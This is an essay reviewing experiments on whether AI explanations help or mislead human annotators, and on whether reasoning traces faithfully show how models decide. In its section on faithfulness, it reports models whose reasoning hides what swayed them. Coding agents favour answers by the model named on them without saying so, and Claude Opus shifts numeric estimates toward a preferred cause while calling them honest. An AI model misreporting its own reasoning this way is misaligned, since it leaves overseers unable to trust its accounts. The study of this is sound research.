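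In the news study, agreement between participants rose from 0.18 to 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha as their labels moved toward GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's labels matched the publisher's rating only about half the time. Nobody had decided that the model's reading should be the standard, so moving people toward it isn't a good reason to want more agreement.

Annotators should correct their slips and, when they work under a policy, apply the same version of it. Someone still has to choose that version, and Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means choosing between values. Annotators who are asked for their own opinion have no such reason to agree. A project that needs both kinds of label can use two questions for each text, such as whether a post breaks the policy and whether the annotator personally finds it hateful. Annotators can then agree about the policy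 without having to change their personal answers.

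## Experiments on tasks with a checkable answer

When a question has a known answer, researchers can tell whether an explanation corrected a person's mistake or led them to adopt the model's mistake. On a contested text, both would count as a switch toward the model's label. The tasks in these experiments include exam problems, trivia, logic puzzles and an invented hiring exercise. In several experiments, the researchers arranged for the AI to be wrong on 30% to 50% of the questions, far more often than a current model would be on most such tasks.

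### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis describe appropriate reliance as avoiding both, which people can do only if they can tell correct advice from wrong.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

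An explanation that makes people accept more of everything reduces underreliance and increases overreliance at the same time. Whether their accuracy rises then depends on how often the AI is right. For questions with two possible answers,

> change in accuracy = *p* × (rise in acceptance of right answers) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

where *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right. Suppose explanations raise both acceptance rates by 10 points. Accuracy stays the same if the AI is right half the time, rises by 8 points if it is right 90% of the time, and falls by 4 points if it is right 30% of the time. Some studies, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, only compare people's accuracy with and without the AI. That comparison can make an explanation look useful when all it did was make people more compliant with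 a good model. The gap between the two acceptance rates is a better guide to whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Accepting more answers, right and wrong

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight trivia questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer appeared either alone or with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, including those for wrong answers.

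In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately chose problems that participants would struggle to check. They asked 125 high-school graduates to judge a reasoning model's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were right. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a defence of the answer written afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

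| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | | | |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| **Palod and colleagues** | | | |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
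| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Defence of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the trivia experiment, the gap is negative in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so many participants would have agreed with Theta's mistakes without any persuasion. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The rise was larger for right answers, which lifted overall accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two rises. Accuracy was higher with sources alone, at 52.6%. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, accuracy would have been higher with explanations alone (72.1%) than with sources alone (69.2%).

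Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided defences are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures support this only in part. The defences raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but the full traces left it unchanged. Palod and colleagues also say that only the two-sided explanation, which gave arguments for and against, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw it judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same percentage as people who saw a trace.

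The paper's results on false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, are also hard to reconcile with its warnings. False trust was highest when people saw only the answer (47.3%). It was lower with every kind of explanation, at 43.9% for the defences, 41.9% for full traces and 40.9% for two-sided explanations.

Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points, or more if some people are generally more trusting than others. The 7-point reduction from the two-sided explanation could therefore be chance. The German law experiment makes a real effect more believable, because arguments on both sides also helped people resist wrong suggestions there.

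People seem to have taken a trace they found helpful as a sign that the answer was right. When they said the trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly. When they said it didn't help, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They said the defences helped in this way in 83% of responses, compared with 56.5% for the traces, even though a different model had written the defences after the answers existed.

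### Knowledge the AI lacks

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested what happens when people know something relevant that the AI doesn't. In it, 752 people played hiring managers and predicted whether each candidate should be hired. A formula based on the candidate's education, experience and personality fit determined the right answer.

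For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted most in the formula, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. For each candidate, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. Some saw no reasoning with the recommendation, some saw one line of reasoning that led to it, and some saw three.

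| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, next 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the first 20 to the next 20 | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Everyone became more accurate with the extra information, but people who saw the AI's reasoning improved less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made participants rely less on what only they knew. The effect is statistically clear but small, since agreement rose by 4 percentage points, or less than one decision in 20. The smaller gain may also be partly due to a higher starting point, because seeing the reasoning had slightly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates.

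The researchers designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second. Extra agreement with it was therefore useful at first and harmful later. Everyone did the halves in the same order, so some of the agreement in the second half could be a habit left over from the first. A comparison with a group that saw personality fit from the start would show how much of it was habit.

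### Traces, summaries and layouts

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do better with a full reasoning trace or a summary. They gave 559 people ten LSAT-style logical reasoning questions and a chatbot that answered five of them correctly.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
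| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People who were given the full trace did worst, but the trace's length may not be the reason. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while the other two groups used GPT-5, which doesn't reveal its full traces. The researchers chose questions on which the two models scored equally, but the models may still have written differently. People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the chatbot's answer.

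The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is easier to interpret, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had the button. The summary increased trust but not the number of correct answers, and the sample was large enough that a benefit of more than about a quarter of a question is unlikely. The scores combine questions the chatbot got right with questions it got wrong. A full trace may have led people to accept more mistakes or to reject more right answers, and the combined scores can't be used to tell which.

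Participants' descriptions of how they worked give some idea of why the reasoning didn't help. In the full-trace group, 35% said they mainly took their answers from the chatbot, and 21% said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the chatbot's reasoning. In the summary group, the figures were 28% and 29%. Some people in the full-trace group found the reasoning so long that they asked the chatbot to shorten it. All three groups greatly overestimated their scores, so traces can't be the main cause of the overconfidence, although the full-trace group overestimated the most.

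Length made no measurable difference in the hiring experiment either, where one line of reasoning was about as influential as three. In the study of political slant, however, longer explanations changed more labels. The longer reasoning in the hiring experiment repeatedly reached the same recommendation, while a longer explanation of a news article can include more details from the text.

The layout of the reasoning may matter more than its length. In Lim and colleagues' comparison of six layouts, people found the planted error in 95.5% of cases when they read plain step-by-step reasoning, 57.1% when the layout began with a plan, and 52.2% when it filled in a reusable template. The first two percentages probably represent 21 of 22 and 12 of 21 cases, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. The comparison with the template is less fair because that layout also included errors in factual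 questions, while the other two did not.

Participants slightly preferred the layout with a plan (13 of 50 chose it, compared with 11 for plain reasoning), so a product team that asked users which layout they liked could pick one that hides mistakes. However, the reasoning without planted errors always led to a right answer, so the study measures how well people find errors in reasoning, not how often they accept a wrong answer.

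### Flawed reasoning and statements of certainty

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied whether the model's reasoning was sound and how much certainty it expressed. Each of 68 people checked six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. In every version of that example, the model correctly answered no. The sound reasoning placed Miami in Florida, while the flawed reasoning placed it in California and then said it was on the Atlantic.

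People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning, which shows that they noticed some of the flaws. The Miami answer is correct despite its flawed reasoning, so someone who knows where Miami is should accept it, and rejecting it because of the reasoning is underreliance. The 86% therefore isn't a rate of overreliance. If the other questions also paired flawed reasoning with correct answers, the experiment can't show whether flawed reasoning helps people catch wrong answers.

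Expressed certainty had a slightly larger effect. People accepted 96% of answers when the explanation ended with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", 91% when there was no such sentence, and 84% when the sentence expressed hesitation instead. The researchers added these sentences to both sound and flawed reasoning, so the sentences did not indicate whether an answer was right. Confident wording had no measurable effect on agreement with moral verdicts, perhaps because a "definitely" in the middle of an argument is easier to miss than a separate sentence about certainty.

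The study found no measurable difference between showing the reasoning immediately, after a delay, and only when people asked for it. Each group had fewer than 25 people, so the study could have detected only a large difference.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from another experiment with LSAT questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten questions each, with answers from ChatGPT that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%, higher than the AI's 60%. Explanations written by human experts raised the score to only 55.5%.

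The AI's explanations reduced both kinds of error. Acceptance of right answers rose from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. Higher acceptance of right answers accounts for 16 of the 24 points gained in overall accuracy, so most of the benefit came from less underreliance. The increase in corrections is less certain because each group saw only 80 wrong answers. The paper also reports the same test statistic for corrections and overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

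Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit for visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. Among 100 participants, those who saw an explanation did no better than those who saw the AI's answer alone, and they corrected only 16% of its mistakes. In a separate study, 27 people solved similar puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy was 49%.

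Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller study, *LLM4Trust*, in which 20 volunteers judged how much one member of an online network trusted another, using a diagram of who trusted whom. Each volunteer answered 12 questions twice, once without help and once with a model's step-by-step reasoning but not its final answer. Withholding the answer makes this the closest of these experiments to ReasonScaffold. With the reasoning, accuracy was 28.97% higher and confidence was 24.73% higher.

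The accuracy figure is probably a relative increase, because two sets of 240 answers can't differ by exactly 28.97 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 64.5% would fit. The volunteers were new to the subject, so they may have learned how the task worked from the reasoning. They also saw every question twice, and the paper doesn't give the order, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Some of it probably did, because one of the models that wrote the explanations was right about two thirds of the time in their main tests on data from this network.

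### Why the results differ

One reason is that readers could check the reasoning more easily in some experiments than in others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it. A written explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to check because the reader has to match each sentence to a shape.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern within their trivia questions. Theta wrongly said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which make the share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Only three explanations contained contradictions, though, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

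Access to the original evidence also helps people catch errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check facts that an AI had extracted from science articles. Of these facts, 30% were wrong. Some people had the whole article, some had three relevant passages, and some had only a model's explanation of the answer. The passages worked about as well as the article. People with explanations accepted more answers and caught fewer errors.

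But people often don't check even when they can. In the trivia experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the answer was wrong, those who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The questions in the larger LSAT experiment were as checkable as those in the smaller one, but summaries didn't improve scores. One likely reason is that people who saw only the answer already did better than the chatbot. In the smaller experiment, they did worse than the AI and rejected over a third of its right answers, so there was more underreliance for explanations to correct.

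The results also depend on how accurate the AI is. A display that makes people more likely to accept the AI's answers will look harmful in an experiment where the AI is right half the time and helpful in a workplace where it is right 95% of the time. But people in that workplace see few mistakes and may stop looking for them, an effect that an experiment with eight or ten questions can't reproduce.

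The small studies also tend to report the largest effects. With 20 people in a group, only a large difference is likely to be statistically significant, so significant results from small studies often overstate the true effect. The experiments with 308, 559 and 752 people found modest changes and are a better guide to how much reasoning typically affects decisions. They don't show that the 24-point gain on the LSAT was due to chance, but someone should repeat that experiment with more people before building a product on it.

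### What carries over to contested texts

The two-by-two table can't be used for a text that competent readers label differently, because there is no single correct label to define its rows. Rates of overreliance, false trust and corrected mistakes therefore can't carry over to such texts. The table does apply when a platform's policy team has already ruled on a set of test posts and annotators have to apply the same policy.

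Findings about how often people accept the AI's answer apply better to subjective labeling, because they don't depend on which answers were right. Visible reasoning made people agree with the AI more often in both the hiring and the trivia experiments, and it would probably do the same when people label contested texts. A sentence about the model's certainty could also sway annotators.

These effects may differ in size when the task is subjective. Most people in the exam experiments could not answer without help, while an annotator who reads a tweet usually has an opinion about it. In the staged puzzle study, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. If annotators behave similarly, a model's reasoning will change few labels on texts they feel sure about and more on texts they are unsure about, where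 variation in human labels is often most informative.

The hiring experiment is most relevant when annotators know something about a text that the model doesn't, such as how members of a community use a reclaimed slur. After reading a fluent analysis, they may give this knowledge too little weight, even if warned that the model lacks it. But participants in the hiring experiment could learn from past decisions how much personality fit mattered. Annotators have no similar record of how much their knowledge of a community matters, so they might abandon it sooner or defend it more stubbornly.

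Sources can help annotators check the factual parts of an explanation, such as whether a phrase is a song lyric or an acronym is a hate group's slogan. Contradictions also give annotators a reason to distrust an explanation before they have decided on a label. For example, an analysis might quote a customer's thanks and then say the customer offered none.

Becoming more confident without becoming more accurate is a mistake on a puzzle, but a contested text has no correct answer to measure accuracy against. The rise in confidence can still do damage if a project sends labels to a second annotator only when the first one is unsure. Explanations could make annotators confident enough that the most disputed texts no longer get a second reading.

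## What the findings mean for claims of transparency

A model that displays its reasoning looks more open than one that gives only a label. Fernandes and colleagues report that companies market reasoning traces as transparency tools, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, notes that people have proposed step-by-step reasoning as a "transparency mechanism" for uses where safety matters. "Transparency" can mean several things here, and evidence for one may not apply to another.

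| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The explanation shows how the model reached its label | When researchers know that something affected the label, the explanation mentions it |
| The explanation lets a reader check the label | Readers get better at telling right labels from wrong ones, by a standard that doesn't come from the model |
| The explanation gives a reader something to contest | Readers who disagree can find the step they reject and say why |

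The companies' marketing implies that a trace shows how the model reached its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they help people check the answer. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava made a more modest claim when they told ReasonScaffold's annotators to treat the reasoning as an argument that could be wrong.

### Whether the explanation shows how the model reached its label

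Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, asking it again with a hint toward one option, and keeping the cases in which the answer changes to that option. The hint probably influenced those answers, so reasoning that doesn't mention it leaves out part of the cause.

Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, and reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer.

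Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each kind of hint, for 41,832 answers in all, and the hints swayed 10,276 of them. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, so the low rates from 2025 don't hold for reasoning models in general. But the rates depend on how the cases are classified, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

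By a rough keyword count, acknowledgements of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. An annotation tool that shows only the justification in the final answer would therefore hide most of these acknowledgements.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value Leakage* that recent models often ignore such hints, which makes the test less informative. They instead tested whether models from the first half of 2026 were influenced by their own preferences. In one test, which is close to annotation, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI scored a file of answers that were all written by a single model but attributed to different ones. Every agent gave higher scores to answers attributed to more capable models. Anthropic's agent also favoured answers attributed to an old Claude model over those attributed to GPT-4o, and OpenAI's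 agent did the reverse on one of two datasets. The agents' messages to the user mostly gave no sign that the names had affected the scores.

In another test, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one case, the good cause won if Claude Opus 4.6 answered 40 million or less. In the summary of its reasoning, the estimate falls from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million, which the summary firmly describes as an honest estimate.

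The researchers set each threshold at the model's median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side about half the time. They therefore measured bias as

> bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

The bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.16 for GPT-5.6. A bias of 0.8 means that about 90% of estimates landed on the good side. Gemini's reasoning often included statements that it was aiming for the good cause, while Claude's often included denials of any influence. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results as a ranking because they developed the tests mainly on Claude models. For Claude Opus 4.8, summaries looked more faithful than the full traces, probably in part because they left out some claims of honesty.

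These biases are visible only across many answers. Betley and colleagues can't tell whether any single answer was biased, even with hundreds of others to compare it with. An annotator who sees one explanation per text has even less evidence.

Political and ethical questions are closer to contested labels. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to test 15 open-weight models. Each scenario, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, came with a clue to the user's own views. The clue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it arrived either in the user's message or through a software tool. For all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to mention tailoring the answer if the clue came through a tool, or if the model had to infer the user's views.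 A labelling system that looks up an annotator's profile or old notes could therefore tailor its explanations to that person without mentioning it.

However, some of the reasoning may not have left anything out. Each scenario came with clues for both sides, and the answers matched the clue only 43% to 58% of the time, depending on how the clue was given. Answers chosen without regard to the clue would match it about half the time, and there would be no tailoring for their reasoning to omit. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model had already taken a firm position without a clue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

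Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence in favour of explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will handle a similar case. Five models acted as observers and predicted the answers of 18 models, with and without the explanations. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

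> gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer. Explanations therefore carry some information about how a model decides.

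But between 5% and 15% of the explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Most of the other questions were predictions from data such as medical or employment records, and the observers were models, so it is unclear how much a person would learn from an explanation of why a tweet is hateful.

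The experiments in which explanations changed people's labels don't show whether those explanations describe how the model reached its own label. GPT-3's arguments moved ratings of the same tweets in both directions, and at most one of two opposing arguments can describe how a model would have reached its label. Whether an argument persuades someone depends on its content and its reader, and neither reveals what happened inside the model. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which people rated answers with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones when they saw the two kinds separately.

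A faithful explanation can also mislead people about the text. Fok and Weld describe a film review that praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. A model labels the review positive and highlights the praise that most influenced it. The highlights accurately show what drove the label, but they draw attention away from the reviewer's conclusion, so someone who skims them can misunderstand the review.

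### Whether a reader can check the label

Fok and Weld illustrate their argument with a maze. If an AI reports only that the maze has a solution, you have to solve it yourself to check. If the AI also draws the path, you can check whether the line crosses a wall, however the AI found it. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision, although it may help people learn over time what a system is good at.

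The evidence for this comes from 29 results in earlier studies. In the five where the explanation let people check the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than people alone or the AI alone.

Fok and Weld classified explanations as checkable or not after the results were available, so the results may have influenced their judgement. For example, they considered written reasons for logical-reasoning questions impossible to check, but Cohen and colleagues later found that people given such reasons scored higher on LSAT questions than the AI did. The theory would be more convincing if, before each experiment, independent raters judged how easy its explanations were to check.

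For subjective labels, it is hard to say what people would be checking. Fok and Weld draw on research showing that a group member who has solved a puzzle can often convince the rest. This requires the group to share a set of terms and rules and to have enough information. The others must be able to recognise a solution, and the solver must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Judgements of taste or value have no answer that anyone can demonstrate this way, so researchers count a group as successful if it reaches a consensus.

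A detailed codebook gives annotators shared rules. Suppose it defines a hateful post as one that attacks a protected group. An explanation can quote the attack and name the group, and an annotator can check both against the post and the codebook. If they match, the annotator has verified that the label follows from the codebook's definition of hate, but not that the definition is a good one.

Annotators who give their own opinion have no such rules to apply, but they can still check parts of an explanation. In "Wow, you actually fixed it this time", they can confirm that the customer wrote "this time" and that the phrase suggests earlier failures, but not whether the criticism outweighs the relief. If an explanation instead claimed that most of the company's customers would hear sarcasm, a survey could test that claim, but an annotator could accept the result and still read the message differently.

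Checking the parts of an explanation can also make people too confident in the explanation as a whole. Every phrase that the model highlighted in the film review does appear there and is praise, but an annotator who confirmed each one would still have the wrong label.

Another of Fok and Weld's mazes suggests a remedy. It has three exits, and the task is to find the nearest. Seeing a path to one exit is little help, but seeing the shortest path to each would let people compare them. Fok and Weld offer this as a conjecture, but it is consistent with Le and colleagues' experiment, in which evidence for every house price helped people resist wrong predictions. The equivalent for a contested text would be the best case for each label. Annotators could compare the cases, although they couldn't measure which was best.

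### Whether a reader can contest the label

An explanation can be useful even if we drop the claim that it reports how the model works. People judge arguments without knowing how their authors arrived at them. Fok and Weld mention the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people often reach an answer quickly and justify it afterwards. The justification may still be a good reason to accept the answer, even though it isn't a true account of how they reached it.

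The strongest case for showing annotators a model's reasoning is that it gives them something specific to agree or disagree with, even if the explanation is unfaithful or the label is wrong. If the model points to the phrase "this time" in a customer's message, the annotator can agree that it matters or reply that the customer is relieved because of the earlier failures. Either way, the project team learns more than it would from the label "positive" alone. A policy team that sees the same reply many times may discover that its codebook has no rule for complaints that also express gratitude.

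However, annotators don't always challenge a model's reasoning. GPT-3's arguments swayed people who rated them unpersuasive, and readers in Park and colleagues' study missed many omissions. Telling annotators that the reasoning is fallible is therefore not enough, and the rest of the procedure has to make it practical for them to disagree.

Annotators need to give their own label and reason before they see the model's, because otherwise they may have no view of their own from which to contest it. Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking for people's own reasoning first, but they didn't test this. In their full-trace group, a button hid the chatbot's answer to encourage people to form their own, but by then people had already read the chatbot's reasoning.

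The display should also include a serious argument for each plausible label, without marking one as the best. Arguments on both sides helped people resist wrong suggestions in the experiment on German law. In Palod and colleagues' study, such arguments helped most when people weren't confident they could solve the problem. People who were familiar with a problem seemed to do better with a trace or a summary, but each group had only 25 participants, so this is weak evidence at best. But even when a text is plainly an insult, a model can write a defence of it, and an annotator who reads that defence may start to doubt a label that nobody would otherwise dispute. Projects could limit two-sided displays to texts on which unaided annotators have already disagreed.

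Annotators should also be able to record an objection, keep their label without extra work, and mark a second label as defensible. Someone on the project has to read what they write. Annotators should see colleagues' written reasons too, because a second model may add little to the first. Letting annotators question the model in a chat might also help, but Fok and Weld caution that interactive explanations take more time and can reinforce people's biases.

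### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act legally requires something close to contestable reasons. The Act has applied to all online intermediaries in the EU since 17 February 2024, according to europeansources.info. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or restricts a user's post must give that user a statement of reasons. According to Prighter's copy of the text, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform that thinks a post breaks its terms must cite the contractual ground it relied on and explain why the post is incompatible with it. It must also tell the user how to complain, use an out-of-court settlement body or go to court. The statement must be "clear and easily comprehensible" and as precise and specific as reasonably possible.

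These duties give the user something to contest. They don't require the explanation to describe how a classifier reached its score, and a platform could meet them with reasons written after the decision. The rule on clarity concerns whether users can understand the statement. It sets no test for whether a fluent but mistaken statement discourages users from making a valid appeal, or for how a model's explanation influenced the moderator's decision.

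Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide for organisations that use high-risk AI systems, the right covers people significantly affected by a decision based on such a system. They can ask the organisation that made the decision, not the company that built the model, for a clear and meaningful explanation. Labelling tweets for a dataset isn't normally a decision about anyone, so the right would seldom apply to annotation.

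The EU's 2026 amendment to the Act made its dates more complicated. Under *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but the main rules for one large class of high-risk systems start only on 2 December 2027. Article 86 isn't postponed, so it appears to apply already. But most of the article that defines high-risk systems is postponed, so it is unclear how far people can use the Article 86 right before 2 December 2027.

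The amending regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to explain their AI systems, including those that form part of very large online platforms. Companies that reply with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risk a fine. This power comes closer to requiring a true account of how a system works than a statement of reasons does, but the account goes to a regulator. Neither that account nor what users can learn by exercising their rights would show that an explanation had changed an annotator's label.

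### What a dataset builder should report

Whoever publishes the labels is in the best position to reveal such a shift. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) asks researchers who use traces as evidence of a model's reasoning to test whether the traces represent how the model decides, and to report the result. Datasets that people labelled with a model's help need a similar rule for the effect on people. A builder could meet it by publishing the following:

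| Subject | What to publish |
|---|---|
| What annotators saw | The full explanation for each text, whether the model's label was visible, any highlighting, and the exact instructions |
| Where the explanation came from | The model, its version and the prompt, and whether the label was fixed before the model wrote its reasons |
| When they saw it | Whether annotators labelled first, how long they waited before the second pass, and the order of the texts |
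| What they chose | Every annotator's label before and after, under an anonymous code, with any reason or objection |

The unaided labels matter most because they let other researchers calculate how often people switched toward the model and whose readings disappeared. Researchers can also use them to test models on labels that no model influenced, which avoids the inflated scores that assisted labels produce. A majority label can't replace the individual labels, because it would stay the same if the vote on a text went from 3–2 to 5–0.

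Collecting an unaided label from everyone is expensive, but a random sample is still very useful. With one unaided label on each of 300 randomly chosen texts, a project could estimate the share that people call negative to within about 6 percentage points. Annotators should label the sample before they first use the tool, so that the model hasn't already influenced how they read.
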